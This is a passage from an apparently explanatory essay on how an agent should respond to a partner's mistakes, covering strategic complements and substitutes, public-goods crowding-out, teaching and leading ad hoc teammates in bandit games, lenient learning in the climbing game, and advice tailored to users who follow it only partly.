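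Competition over quantities typically produces substitutes and competition over prices typically produces complements, but Bulow and colleagues point out that either kind of competition can produce either result. One of their examples of complements is competition over quantities when demand has constant elasticity, which means that a one per cent rise in price always cuts sales by the same percentage. In a simple version, customers spend 100 in total whatever the price, and two firms can each make units at a cost of 1 per unit. If a firm makes a units and its rival makes b, the firm earns 100a/(a + b) − a, and its best output is 10√b − b.

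| Rival's output | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent's best output** | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 |
| **Agent's profit** | 49 | 36 | 25 | 16 | 9 |

If a rival that usually makes 16 units makes only 9, the agent should cut its own output from 24 to 21. If a rival that usually makes 49 makes only 36, the agent should expand from 21 to 24. The agent changes its output in the same direction as the rival's error when the agent is the larger firm, and in the opposite direction when it is the smaller. Its profit rises in both cases, so knowing only whether the rival's error helped or hurt the agent is not enough to predict its response.

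Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985), in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, applied the same distinction to large groups in which some people form expectations better than others. The question is how much a given share of poor reasoners can move the group. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, found that naive agents have a disproportionate effect on the economy under complementarity. Fehr and Tyran explain that sophisticated people then have an incentive to partly imitate the naive, which magnifies the error. Under substitutes, sophisticated people act in the opposite direction, which reduces the error.

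Suppose each person's best choice moves by k for every unit that the group's average moves from its normal level. A share s of the group is naive and chooses d units too high, while the rest foresee this and respond optimally. The average then rises by D, where D = sd + (1 − s)kD, so D = sd/(1 − (1 − s)k). If a fifth of the group chooses 10 units too high and nobody else responds, the average rises by 2. If k is 0.75, the average rises by 5, because the others each raise their choice by 3.75. If k is −0.75, it rises by only 1.25.

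A sophisticated minority can keep a group close to the rational result if it responds strongly enough in the opposite direction to the others' errors. Suppose four-fifths of the group err by 10 and the rest shift their actions by k = −15 times the change in the group's average. The average then rises by 2 instead of 8. Traders who buy or sell heavily when a price is slightly wrong behave this way, if they have the money. The calculation assumes that the sophisticated know how many people are naive and how far wrong they are.

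Fehr and Tyran add that the payoffs may affect how often people make mistakes. Under complements, everyone else moves towards the person who errs, so that person ends up close to their own best choice and loses little. Under substitutes, everyone else moves away, and the same error leads to a larger loss. In the calculation above, a naive member ends up 6.25 units from their best choice when k is 0.75 and about 10.9 units when k is −0.75. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, it is roughly three times as large when k is −0.75. People who notice their losses should therefore correct their mistakes sooner under substitutes, which leaves the agent with less to offset. This argument applies to people who each bear the losses from their own choices. A team member who shares one payoff with everyone else may not see how much their mistake reduced it.

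The same reasoning applies to differences in motive. Camerer and Fehr (2006), in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, argue that a selfish minority can lead a group to an uncooperative outcome if its behaviour gives the unselfish majority a reason to copy it. A public-spirited minority can likewise sustain cooperation among mostly selfish people. They also apply the point to skill, arguing that players who think several steps ahead may "mimic or erase" the effect of those who barely think ahead. The payoffs determine the agent's best response to its co-players' behaviour in the same way whether that behaviour comes from confusion, laziness or generosity.

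### Making up for someone who gives too little

Economists have worked out partial offsetting most fully for the private funding of public goods. A public good, such as a street light, benefits everyone in a group once somebody has paid for it. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian set out the standard model in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Each person divides their income between private spending and a contribution, and cares about their own private spending and the group's total contribution. Whether a small contribution is a mistake depends on the contributor's aims, but either way the others must decide how much more to give when one person gives less than usual.

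The model in Cornes and Hartley's *Aggregative Public Good Games* (2003) assumes that people always want more of both the private and the public good, that contributions add up, that a unit of contribution costs everyone the same, and that both goods are normal, meaning that a richer person would choose more of each. Let M be the agent's income and B what the others give. The agent is like someone with an income of M + B, except that it can't turn the others' contributions back into private spending. If Q(M + B) is the total contribution it wants, its own contribution is Q(M + B) − B.

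If B falls by 1, the agent is in effect poorer by 1. Because both goods are normal, it wants less of each, and the desired total falls by between 0 and 1. The slope of its contribution with respect to B is Q′ − 1, which lies between −1 and 0, so the agent makes up part of any shortfall but never all of it.

Suppose the agent has an income M of 100 and always wants to split M + B equally between the two goods, where B is what the others give. When the others give 40, it wants a total of 70 and contributes 30. When they give only 20, it wants a total of 60 and contributes 40, replacing 10 of the missing 20. If the others give 120, the agent contributes nothing, and it still contributes nothing if they give only 110.

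*On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley, 1996) uses the two-person version of the model to show geometrically how normality limits the slope from both sides. If the public good were inferior, so that people wanted less of it as they grew richer, Q′ would be negative and the agent would replace more than the whole shortfall. If private spending were inferior, Q′ would exceed 1 and the agent would respond to a stingy partner by cutting its own contribution.

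*Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990) assumes that each unit of private spending is always worth the same to the agent, so its income doesn't affect how much of the public good it wants. In this special case, the agent can replace a partner's lost contribution exactly one for one. An agent that would give 30 on its own tops up the partner's contribution to reach a total of 30. If the partner's contribution falls from 20 to 10, the agent raises its own from 10 to 20. If the partner's falls from 35 to 25, the agent raises its own only from 0 to 5, because 25 is 5 short of 30.

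Full replacement can also happen with normal goods if the money the partner fails to give ends up with the agent. In the example above, suppose the others give 20 less because 20 of their income has moved to the agent. M + B is still 140, so the agent still wants a total of 70 and raises its contribution by the full 20. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review the general result that redistributing income among contributors leaves the total unchanged, provided that everyone affected was contributing before and still contributes afterwards. The result fails when the transfer involves someone who gives nothing.

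Many small responses can together offset almost all of a cut in contributions. Cornes and Hartley calculate how total contributions change when the contributors as a group gain or lose income. If each would put half of an extra unit of M + B towards the public good, the total changes by 1/11 of the gain or loss with 10 contributors and by 1/101 with 100. The same calculation applies when an extra person, whose contribution the others take as given, contributes less. If that person gives 11 less and ten others respond, each of the ten gives 1 more, so together they replace 10 of the 11 and the total falls by only 1. An observer who watched just one of the ten would see only a small adjustment.

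The models above assume that people know how much the others will give. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors have private information, crowding-out, the fall in private giving when someone else provides more, can be less than, equal to, or more than one for one. The limits that normality places on the slope therefore depend on what contributors know about one another as well as on their tastes.

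A partner who knows that the agent will make up the difference has a reason to give less on purpose. Varian studies this by letting one person commit to a contribution first. In his example, the first person would provide 1 unit if nobody else gave. If the second person would provide more than about 0.37 units alone, the first does better by giving nothing and accepting the smaller amount. Varian concludes that the ability to commit makes free riding worse, and that the total is typically smaller than when both people choose at once. A partner's low contribution may therefore be a response to the agent's habit of offsetting, even if it looks to the agent like a mistake.

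Contributors in these models act in their own interest. An agent that shares its co-players' goals may respond more strongly to the same substitutes. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025) gives a cost function for vehicles of one carrier that share roads. Each vehicle bears a cost αa² from its own traffic a, and a congestion cost βa(a + b) that also depends on the other vehicle's traffic b. By the slope formula, a vehicle that minimises only its own cost reduces its traffic by β/(2α + 2β) for each extra unit the other sends. A vehicle that minimises the carrier's total cost reduces its traffic by twice as much, because it also counts the delay it causes the other vehicle. If α and β are equal and one vehicle mistakenly sends 4 extra units, a selfish partner offsets 1 of them by cutting its own traffic, and a partner that minimises the total cost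 offsets 2.

### What this leaves of the inevitability claim

The payoff view is compatible with much of the proof by Swaminathan and Danks. When an agent can adjust its action finely and isn't at a limit, its best response stays exactly the same after a co-player's slip only in special cases, such as when the cross effect u_ab is zero. A slight change to the payoffs is enough to remove these cases. So in smooth tasks where the players' actions interact, almost any mistake makes some other action at least slightly better. Swaminathan and Danks assume that a better action exists. The tank example shows why one would, since the original action beats its neighbours by so little that even a weak interaction is enough to put one of them ahead.

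Such an action may be only slightly better. For a slip of size δ, the gain from adjusting is about ½(u_ab²/|u_aa|)δ², so a slip one tenth as large offers one hundredth of the gain. If the partner at the tank pumps 4.8 instead of 5, the payoff falls by 1.04, and the best adjustment recovers 0.02. If changing policy itself reduces the payoff by more than 0.02, it is optimal to keep the current policy. A learning agent might not notice the difference either. If the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs about 20,000 trials of each option before a difference of 0.02 is twice its standard error.

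On this view, an agent's optimal policy can change in response to a co-player's mistake without making up for it. The larger firm in the market example changes its output after every small error by its rival, always in the same direction as the error. The policy need not change at all when the agent has a dominant action, has only a few widely spaced options, or is already at the limit of what it can do. The optimality of the agent's policy doesn't determine how often people give AI systems tasks in which one party's effort can replace the other's.

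A weakness of the payoff view is that its condition, that I exceeds m, is true by definition, much like the proof it corrects, because it only rearranges the statement that another action is now better. The condition is still useful because it breaks that statement into payoffs that someone can estimate separately. The café example has four, and the hardest to learn is what salads earn when the oven is cold, because an agent that makes pies every day never finds out. All of these calculations also take the co-player's action as given. They show how often the partner can forget the oven before the agent should switch to salads, but they leave out the value of reminding the partner to light it.

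## The view that the agent should improve its partner instead of adapting to its mistakes

In the café, the agent has good reason to make salads instead of pies if its partner forgets to light the oven half the time. But with salads, a cold oven cuts the takings only from 7 to 6, whereas with pies it cuts them from 10 to 0. If the partner considers the effort of lighting the oven equivalent to losing 2 in takings, lighting it is worthwhile for pies but not for salads, so the agent's best response to the mistake removes the partner's reason to stop making it.

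Suppose the agent keeps making pies instead, and after two weeks of poor takings the partner learns to light the oven every day. Pies average 5 a day during those 14 days, whereas salads would have averaged 6.5, so the café loses 21 by sticking with pies. Afterwards it takes 10 a day instead of 6.5, which makes up the loss in six days. The argument for improving a partner is that the agent's behaviour affects what the partner does later, so it can be worth accepting worse results for a while.

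Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, attribute trained agents' failures with new partners partly to free-riding during training, when one agent leaves work to another. If the other agent learns to do that work, the pair may do well in training even though the free rider never learns to do its share. Qu and colleagues propose training agents to guard against the risk that a partner deviates, and show that such agents free-ride less or not at all in collaborative games.

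Much of the theory on improving a partner comes from research on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with teammates it has never coordinated with. The designer controls only that agent, so the agent improves its partner's actions by influencing what the partner observes, while the partner's rule for choosing actions stays the same. Teaching or leading a partner this way is still a best response, but to a rule that reacts over many rounds rather than to a fixed action.

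### Teaching a partner who goes by past results

*To Teach or not to Teach?* (Stone and Kraus, 2010) describes an old robot that collects cans from two beaches. It tries each beach once and then always goes to the one with the higher average yield so far. Nobody can reprogram it any more. A new robot collects cans while the old one recharges. It knows the average yield of every beach and can also reach a third, better one. Each robot sees where the other goes and how many cans it brings back. The new robot can go to the best beach every time, or it can sometimes visit one of the old robot's beaches to show the old robot what that beach yields.

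Stone and Kraus turn this story into a cooperative bandit with three options, or arms. The top arm has the highest average payoff, μ\*, followed by the middle arm with μ1 and the bottom arm with μ2. The teacher knows these averages and can pull any arm, while the learner doesn't know them and can pull only the middle or bottom arm. The learner tries any untested arm first, then pulls whichever of its two arms has the higher average payoff so far, counting both agents' pulls. The two agents take turns, starting with the teacher, for a known number of rounds, and the team earns the sum of all the payoffs.

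The teacher's and learner's payoffs are added together, as the two translators' are. In any single round, the value of the teacher's pull doesn't depend on the learner's, so the interaction is zero and a teacher considering only that round has no reason to leave the top arm. But the teacher's pull also changes the learner's record of past results, which may change the learner's next choice.

For example, suppose the three arms have average payoffs of 10, 9 and 5. The learner has seen one payoff of 6 from the middle arm and one of 7 from the bottom arm, so it wrongly prefers the bottom arm. One round remains. If the teacher pulls the top arm, the learner pulls the bottom arm and the team's expected total is 10 + 5 = 15. If the teacher pulls the middle arm and gets more than 8, that arm's observed average rises above 7 and the learner switches to it. If this happens more than half the time,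 the team's expected total is more than 9 + 7 = 16. Stone and Kraus add that teaching is still better here if the learner picks an arm at random 1 per cent of the time.

They also prove that several choices can never be optimal, whatever the distributions of the payoffs:

- The teacher should never pull the bottom arm. In the last round, doing so earns at most μ2 + μ1, while pulling the top arm earns at least μ\* + μ2. With more rounds left, the proof compares any plan that starts with the bottom arm to an alternative. In the alternative, the teacher keeps pulling the top arm until it can use the learner's results to work out what would have happened under the original plan, and then follows that plan for the remaining rounds. The extra pulls of the top arm are worth more than the rounds the original plan loses at the end. If the teacher never reaches that point, the alternative still earns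 more, because it includes more pulls of the top arm and fewer of the bottom arm.
- The teacher should not teach when the middle arm already has the higher average, because the learner is about to pull it anyway.
- The teacher should not teach while the learner still has an untested arm, since the learner will try that arm unprompted.

To prove the second result, suppose the teacher plans to pull the middle arm now, with at least two rounds left. It could instead pull the top arm twice. Between those pulls the learner would pull the middle arm itself, and after them it would make the same choice it would have made after the teacher's demonstration. The teacher could then follow its original plan one round late. This delay loses the final round of the original plan, worth at most μ\* + μ1, but adds two pulls of the top arm, worth 2μ\*, so delaying is better. With three arms, then, teaching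 can be worthwhile only if the learner has tried both of its arms and its record doesn't already favour the better one.

When that condition holds, whether the teacher should demonstrate the middle arm depends on the numbers. Suppose each arm pays either 1 or 0, with success probabilities p\*, p1 and p2 for the top, middle and bottom arms. With one round left, the teacher should demonstrate the middle arm only if a success would make the learner switch to it and p\* − p1 < p1(p1 − p2). The left side is the teacher's expected loss from leaving the top arm, and the right side is the chance of a successful demonstration times the learner's expected gain from switching.

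For longer games, Stone and Kraus use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. The state is the number of rounds left, plus the number of pulls and successes on each of the learner's arms. With no rounds left, every state is worth zero. With one round left, the program calculates the values of teaching and not teaching in every state the agents could reach, and stores the larger one. It uses these stored values to do the same with two rounds left, and so on. The amount of computation grows at most with the fifth power of the number of rounds.

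Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013), in *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate*, the journal version of this work, give a case in which the top, middle and bottom arms succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.16. The middle arm has succeeded once in three pulls and the bottom arm twice in five, so the learner prefers the bottom arm. Working through the recursion gives these expected totals:

| Rounds left | Teacher starts by teaching | Teacher starts with the top arm |
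|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 1.354 | 1.320 |
| 3 | 2.119 | 2.155 |

With one round left, teaching gives up 0.1 in expected reward and brings an expected gain of only 0.096. With two rounds left, the gain can last longer. If the teacher pulls the top arm first, the learner pulls the bottom arm in both rounds, and the expected reward is 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66 per round, or 1.32 in total. If the teacher pulls the middle arm first, it earns 0.4 on average. A success raises that arm's record to two successes in four pulls, so the learner switches to it, and the expected reward from the rest of the game is 1.156. After a failure, the learner stays on the bottom arm, and the expected reward from the rest is 0.82. The expected total with teaching is therefore 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.156 + 0.6 × 0.82, or about 1.354, which is higher than the 1.32 without it.

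With three rounds left, the learner can correct itself without help. The bottom arm will probably fail twice in a row, which would lower its record to two successes in seven pulls, below the middle arm's one in three. The learner would then switch for the last round. The teacher should not teach with three or four rounds left, but teaching is best again with five to at least 16 rounds left.

Whether the teacher should teach can depend on how the learner breaks ties. If the bottom arm fails once, its record becomes two in six, level with the middle arm's. The algorithm assumes that the learner then stays with the bottom arm. If the learner switched instead, not teaching would be better with two rounds left too. The amount of evidence also matters, even when the success rate is the same. With four rounds left, the teacher should not teach if the middle arm has succeeded once in three pulls,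 but should teach if it has succeeded twice in six.

Teaching is also rare in the situations that Stone and Kraus calculate. For the same three arms and 15 rounds, starting from one success in one pull of each of the learner's arms, 80,300 of the 81,600 decisions that the program computed were not to teach. In general, at least 90 per cent of its decisions were not to teach, even when teaching was the right first move. These figures count every reachable state once, however unlikely, so they don't show how often a teacher would teach in practice. A few demonstrations can be enough, after which the teacher can go back to the top arm.

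If the learner has more than two arms, the teacher may need to steer it toward a mediocre one. In one example from Stone and colleagues, the teacher's own arm succeeds with probability 0.101 and the learner's three arms with probabilities 0.1, 0.095 and 0.0001. The worst arm has had lucky results, and the learner will switch to it if the best of the three fails once more. With two rounds left, the teacher does best to pull the 0.095 arm, because a success would keep the learner from switching to the worst arm. This raises the expected total only from 0.3202 to 0.3215.

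All these results require the teacher to know how rewarding each arm is and exactly how the learner chooses. A teacher therefore has an easier job than the helper in an assistive bandit, because the helper must infer what a person wants from choices the person makes while still learning.

### Leading a partner who responds to recent moves

Besides giving a partner evidence about the payoffs, as a teacher does, an agent can lead a partner who responds to the agent's own past actions. In the matrix from the start, the joint optimum of a2 and b2 is worth 40, but the players are at a0 and b0, worth 25. Suppose the teammate B always plays the best response to A's previous action. If A switches straight to a2, the total payoff by the third round is higher than if A had stayed at a0. A can do slightly better by playing a1 first, which brings B to b1, and then a2.

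| A's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Each later round | Total shortfall from 40 a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at a0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 15 more every round |
| Jump to a2 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Play a1 once, then a2 | 10 | 33 | 40 | 40 | 37 |

The intermediate step reduces the loss because the agent never takes an action that fits badly with the partner's current one. Similarly, a trainer who wants a colleague to change a whole routine might change one part at a time.

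A partner with a longer memory responds more slowly. Suppose B looks at A's last three actions and expects A to choose among them in the same proportions. If A jumps straight to a2, it now has to play a2 twice before B leaves b0, for a total loss of 2 × 40 = 80. If A goes through a1, it has to play a1 twice to bring B to b1, then a2 three times to bring B to b2, for a total loss of 2 × 30 + 3 × 7 = 81, so the direct jump is now slightly better. Stone and colleagues print a wider gap because they count a loss of 25 instead of 15 for the starting round of the gradual route, but the ranking is the same. Jumping now overtakes staying at a0 only in the sixth round.

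When the partner remembers only one move, dynamic programming can again find the best route efficiently. The route never needs more steps than the number of actions available to the player with fewer actions, because returning to an earlier row or column would waste moves. With longer memories the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases quickly. Intermediate steps become more useful as the number of actions grows. Stone and colleagues found that 44 in 1,000 random matrices with three actions per player had a starting point from which an intermediate step was best, compared with 928 in 1,000 when each player had ten actions.

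A partner's randomness can change which joint action the agent should lead it towards. In another of their matrices, the best joint action earns 100 and the second-best earns 99. If the partner picks its action at random, the agent's part of the best earns 84.5 on average and its part of the second-best earns 86.75. By the threshold m/I from the payoff view, the second-best becomes the better target once the partner acts at random more than about 31 per cent of the time.

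The agent does not always have to lead. *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues) considers two agents who each choose one part of a joint action, such as a person and a robot stacking different ingredients of a burger. Each sees what the other does, but one often fails to notice when a customer is pleased and records a failure. If each runs a standard bandit algorithm on its own records, they may aim for different joint actions and carry out neither.

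Bıyık and colleagues propose that the agent with the better view of the rewards should lead. The leader uses a standard algorithm to pick a promising joint action and plays its own part of it. The other agent predicts the leader's move from its recent moves and chooses the most promising reply, allowing for uncertainty. In the version they analyse, the leader plays each choice twice and the follower predicts that the leader will repeat its last move, so the prediction is right at least half the time. They prove that the team's total loss compared with always playing the best joint action grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The leader helps its less informed partner coordinate by being predictable, even though the two can't talk.

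### Waiting for a partner who is still exploring

Sometimes a partner plays badly only because it is still exploring. An agent that adapts too soon can learn to avoid the action the team will need later. The standard example is the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier (1998) introduced in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Both players receive the payoff in the chosen cell of the payoff matrix.

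| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 | Average if the partner plays at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **Agent plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| **Agent plays 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same averages. Both players must choose their first action to get the best joint payoff, 11. But if the partner chooses at random, the agent's first action has the lowest average payoff of the three and its third has the highest.

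If the partner intends to play its first action but chooses at random with probability e, the agent averages 11(1 − e) − 6.33e from its first action and 1.67e from its third. The first action remains best until e passes 11/19, or about 0.58. In the other player's role, the payoffs differ slightly and the threshold is 11/21, or about 0.52. An agent can therefore reasonably keep playing its part of the joint optimum with a rather erratic partner, but not with one that has no preference for the right action.

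Two learners often start in that position. At first both explore at random, and each finds that its third action pays best. Once the partner settles on its third action, the agent does better with its second, which earns 6 instead of 5. The partner then also moves to its second action, which raises the payoff to 7. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this climb from the third action to the second. The players stop there because neither can do better by changing alone. Each player moved towards what paid best at the time, but together they end up 4 short of the joint optimum in every round.

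Fulda and Ventura call this problem action shadowing in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*. It occurs when an action that could lead to a better joint result looks worse than another action. A learner that keeps one estimate for each of its own actions averages the results over everything its partner did. In the climbing game, the estimate for the first action combines the payoffs 11, −30 and 0. When this averaging draws learners towards actions that do tolerably well with almost any partner, researchers call it relative overgeneralisation.

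Fulda and Ventura prove that a team of cooperative Q-learners will play optimally if each learner finds a best response to the others, no best response shadows the best joint action, and there is only one best joint action. Two players who settle for 7 in the climbing game meet the first condition, because each is playing a best response, and the last, because only one joint action yields 11. The theorem therefore helps explain how a team can fail even when no member is making a mistake given what the others do.

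Letting the agents see each other's actions does not solve the problem. Claus and Boutilier compared ordinary learners with learners that kept a separate value for every joint action, and found little difference in performance. The better-informed learners could discover that the first cell was worth 11, but they still weighted that value by how often their partner had chosen the matching action. Fulda and Ventura's method also records every joint action, but when a player sees a reward at least as high as the best value on record, it becomes more likely to repeat the action it took to help produce that reward. The players therefore aim for the best joint result instead of the best reply to each other's current habits.

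Lenient learning applies a similar idea when agents can't see each other's actions. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) describes a version of Q-learning that at first ignores most low rewards, because an exploring partner may have caused them. Each action has a temperature that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5 per cent each time the agent uses the action. The learner always moves its estimate towards a reward that is at least as high as the estimate, but moves it towards a lower reward only with a probability that rises as the temperature falls.

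At the default setting, that probability is 2 per cent at first, 39 per cent after about 640 uses of the action, and 99 per cent after about 1,100. Because the probability starts low, the learner's estimate for its first action in the climbing game can rise towards 11 while its partner is still choosing poorly. Later the learner takes nearly every reward into account, good or bad.

The gradual change matters because a low reward can also be due to bad luck. Suppose an action gives a reward of 30 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Its average reward is 3, but a learner that remembers only its best result will value it at 30 and prefer it to an action that always gives 11. Wei and Luke tested this on a version of the climbing game in which the rewards vary randomly around the same averages. They ran each method 10,000 times, tuning it separately for each game, and counted the runs that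 ended at the joint optimum.

| Learning method | Fixed rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,763 |
| Always keeps the best result seen | 10,000 | 3,874 |
| Lenient learning | 9,999 | 9,016 |

Permanent optimism always works when bad results can come only from the partner, but fails in most runs when they can also come from chance. Lenient learning does well in both games because exploration declines over time while rewards stay random. But the learner can't tell from a single round whether exploration or chance caused a bad result, so someone has to choose how quickly its lenience fades. Wei and Luke's tuned learner remained lenient for roughly 4,000 uses of an action when rewards were fixed and about 1,200 when they were random.

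Learners that reach the joint optimum, where both play their first action, may not stay there. If one keeps exploring, the resulting payoffs of −30 can lower the other's estimate of its first action until it stops choosing it, and the pair moves to a worse outcome. Wei and Luke reduce this risk by making each learner stop exploring once its average temperature falls below 2. They also cite earlier experiments in which lenient learners readily reached the best outcome with each other but struggled when paired with other algorithms.

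More recent methods use optimism in larger learning systems. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports a total of 275 on a repeated climbing game, equivalent to 25 rounds at 11 each, while methods without the optimistic update earned between 150 and 175. Researchers still use the game to test coordination, for instance in *QSIM* (2026).

An agent that already knows the payoffs can make learning much easier for its partner by not adapting to the partner's exploration. If the agent always plays its first action, the partner faces a simple bandit whose three arms have payoffs of 11, −30 and 0. A partner that tries each arm once and keeps the best will find the joint optimum after three rounds. The team's total over those rounds is −19, compared with 21 if it had settled for 7 each time. The pair then earns 4 more per round than it would by settling, so it makes up the 40-point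 difference after ten more rounds.

### Crowds and partners that do not improve

In a large group, a few people who choose well may not be enough to correct everyone else. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who arrive one at a time, see all previous ratings and choose between two products. Each customer chooses only once, so has no reason to try a product for the benefit of others. Suppose one product satisfies 60 per cent of customers and the other 40 per cent, and each starts with a single rating. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better product starts with a bad rating and the worse one with a good rating. If everyone then picks the product with the higher average, nobody will ever try the better one again.

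The total loss then grows in proportion to the number of customers. Banihashem and colleagues prove that such failures still have a positive probability when there are many initial ratings, and when customers are moderately optimistic or pessimistic about products with few ratings. Pessimism doesn't help, because it discourages customers from trying the product they know least about.

An optimistic customer judges a product by its average rating plus a bonus, which is larger when the product has fewer ratings. Even a small share of optimists can greatly reduce the expected loss, because everyone sees the ratings they leave, though the group takes longer to benefit when optimists are rarer. But if the strength of their optimism is fixed, some chance of permanent failure remains, even if every customer is an optimist. To eliminate the long-run loss per customer, optimism has to grow with the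 number of customers.

Customers who choose several times can still explore too little as a group, even though each has a reason to explore for their own benefit. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) show this in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*. In their model, each person makes a short series of choices, such as several attempts to get an AI system to write a CV, and each attempt deducts a small amount from the person's payoff. Once the better option has a poor enough record, one person has too few attempts left to make trying it worthwhile. For any fixed length of series, the group still has a positive probability of abandoning the better option, and the expected loss still grows in proportion to the number of people.

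These results support the case for teaching, because they show that a group can stay wrong unless somebody explores for the sake of others. They also show that a good chooser has to do more than make the best use of the available ratings. In the example with two products, a customer who just follows the ratings will never try the neglected, better product. If the optimist or informed customer tries it and gets a good result, its average will rise from 0 to one half. The worse product's average will by then be close to 0.4, so other customers will start trying the better one again.

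None of this works on a partner whose behaviour doesn't depend on what it sees, such as a teammate who always plays b0 in the matrix game. If agent A doesn't know which kind of teammate it has, it can test B by playing a1 and then a2. With ten rounds left, A will earn 363 if B responds to its last move, 113 more than by staying at a0. If B stays at b0, A can return to a0 after two rounds, having lost 40. The test is therefore worthwhile if the chance that B responds is above 40/153, or about 26 per cent. With 100 rounds left, a chance of 3 per cent is enough.

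## When one decision follows another

The doctor who adds 2 to every report still responds to the reports, so the adviser can correct the treatment by reporting 2 less. Many people instead either follow a piece of advice or ignore it and do what they usually do. Suppose that, in a single decision, a person follows advice with probability α, the recommended action is worth r(a), and the person's usual action is worth r(h). The expected reward is αr(a) + (1 − α)r(h). Only the first term depends on the advice, so the adviser should still recommend the best action, however rarely the person listens.

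That reasoning fails when an action affects what the person faces next, which Swaminathan and Danks's proof assumes does not happen. Following one good suggestion may put a person in a situation where ignoring the next leads to a bad outcome, and the adviser may do better to keep them out of that situation.

### Good advice that the user half follows

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example with two junctions. Going left at the first junction ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to the second junction, where left earns −1 and right earns 1. The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced user would go left at the first junction and earn 0.5, but would choose at random if they reached the second.

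Suppose an assistant always suggests going right. At each junction, the user follows the suggestion with probability α and otherwise acts by habit.

| What the user does | Probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the first suggestion | 1 − α | 0.5 |
| Follows the first, ignores the second | α(1 − α) | 0 |
| Follows both | α² | 1 |

The expected reward is (1 − α)/2 + α². The user earns 0.5 alone, so the assistant changes the reward by α(α − ½), which is negative for every α between 0 and ½. The reward is lowest, at 0.4375, when α is ¼. A user who follows a quarter of the assistant's suggestions would therefore be better off without it, even though the suggestions are perfect for the task.

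We can find the best advice for this user by working backward from the second junction. At that junction, suggesting right earns α on average, because the user follows the suggestion with probability α and otherwise chooses at random, which averages zero. Suggesting left earns −α. The assistant should therefore suggest right, which makes reaching the second junction worth α. Going left at the first junction is worth 0.5, so the assistant should suggest right there if α is above ½ and left if α is below ½. With a user who follows a quarter of the suggestions, it should suggest left, which the user was going to do anyway, and this brings the reward back up to 0.5.

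The user's mistakes at the second junction can change the advice at the first. The condition is the same as in one-shot games, except that the value of the next situation replaces the immediate payoff. If the user made no later mistakes, going right would be worth 1 and going left 0.5, a margin of 0.5. Mistakes at the second junction reduce the value of going right by 1 − α and don't affect the value of going left, so the interaction is 1 − α. The advice changes when 1 − α exceeds 0.5.

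How much adherence the assistant needs depends on how bad the user's habits are. If the user would always go left at the second junction, suggesting right at the first is worthwhile only when α is above ¾. If the user would go right three times in four without help, the second junction is worth at least 0.5 even when the user ignores the assistant, and suggesting right is never harmful.

The best advice moves towards the user's habit in the junction example, but in other tasks it moves against it. Suppose a machine will break down on Wednesday, at a cost of 10, unless its owner repairs it on Monday for 3 or on Tuesday for 2. The ideal plan is to repair it on Tuesday. But if the owner follows advice to repair with probability α and otherwise waits, advising a repair only on Tuesday costs 2α + 10(1 − α) on average. Advising it on Monday as well is cheaper whenever α is below ⅞. If the owner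 follows the advice half the time, this cuts the average cost from 6 to 4.5. The adviser offsets the owner's tendency to wait by recommending the repair earlier than a reliable owner would need.

Both answers come from the same calculation. Dieckow and Murena replace the task with a modified MDP, in which suggesting an action leads to that action's usual results with probability α and to the results of the user's own policy otherwise. The best policy in the modified task is the best advice. They state as a lemma that, for a user whose policy and acceptance probabilities the assistant knows, this advice satisfies

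V\*(s) ≥ V_advised(s) ≥ V_alone(s)

in every state s. V\* is the value of acting optimally throughout, and the other two terms are the values that the user achieves with and without the advice. The first inequality holds because no way of acting can beat the optimum. The second holds because every state has some action worth at least as much as the user's average there, so the assistant always has a suggestion that does no harm. Suggestions that are ideal for the task carry no such guarantee, as the junctions show.

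In the experiment with known users, simulated users crossed a grid to reach a target worth 1, losing 0.01 with each step. Landmarks attracted or repelled them, so they tended to stray from the best route. Over 20 random sets of such preferences, Dieckow and Murena found that advice fitted to the user led to a higher average reward than task-optimal advice, with less variation. The difference was largest when users rarely accepted suggestions. The experiment used a toy grid and no real people, so it confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but can't show how often they hold.

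### Designing advice around a person's habits

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, developed the general theory of such advice. Their model, the adherence-aware MDP, combines an ordinary MDP with the person's habitual policy and an adherence level θ, the probability that the person follows the advice at any given step. The person's effective policy in each state is then

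effective policy = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × habit.

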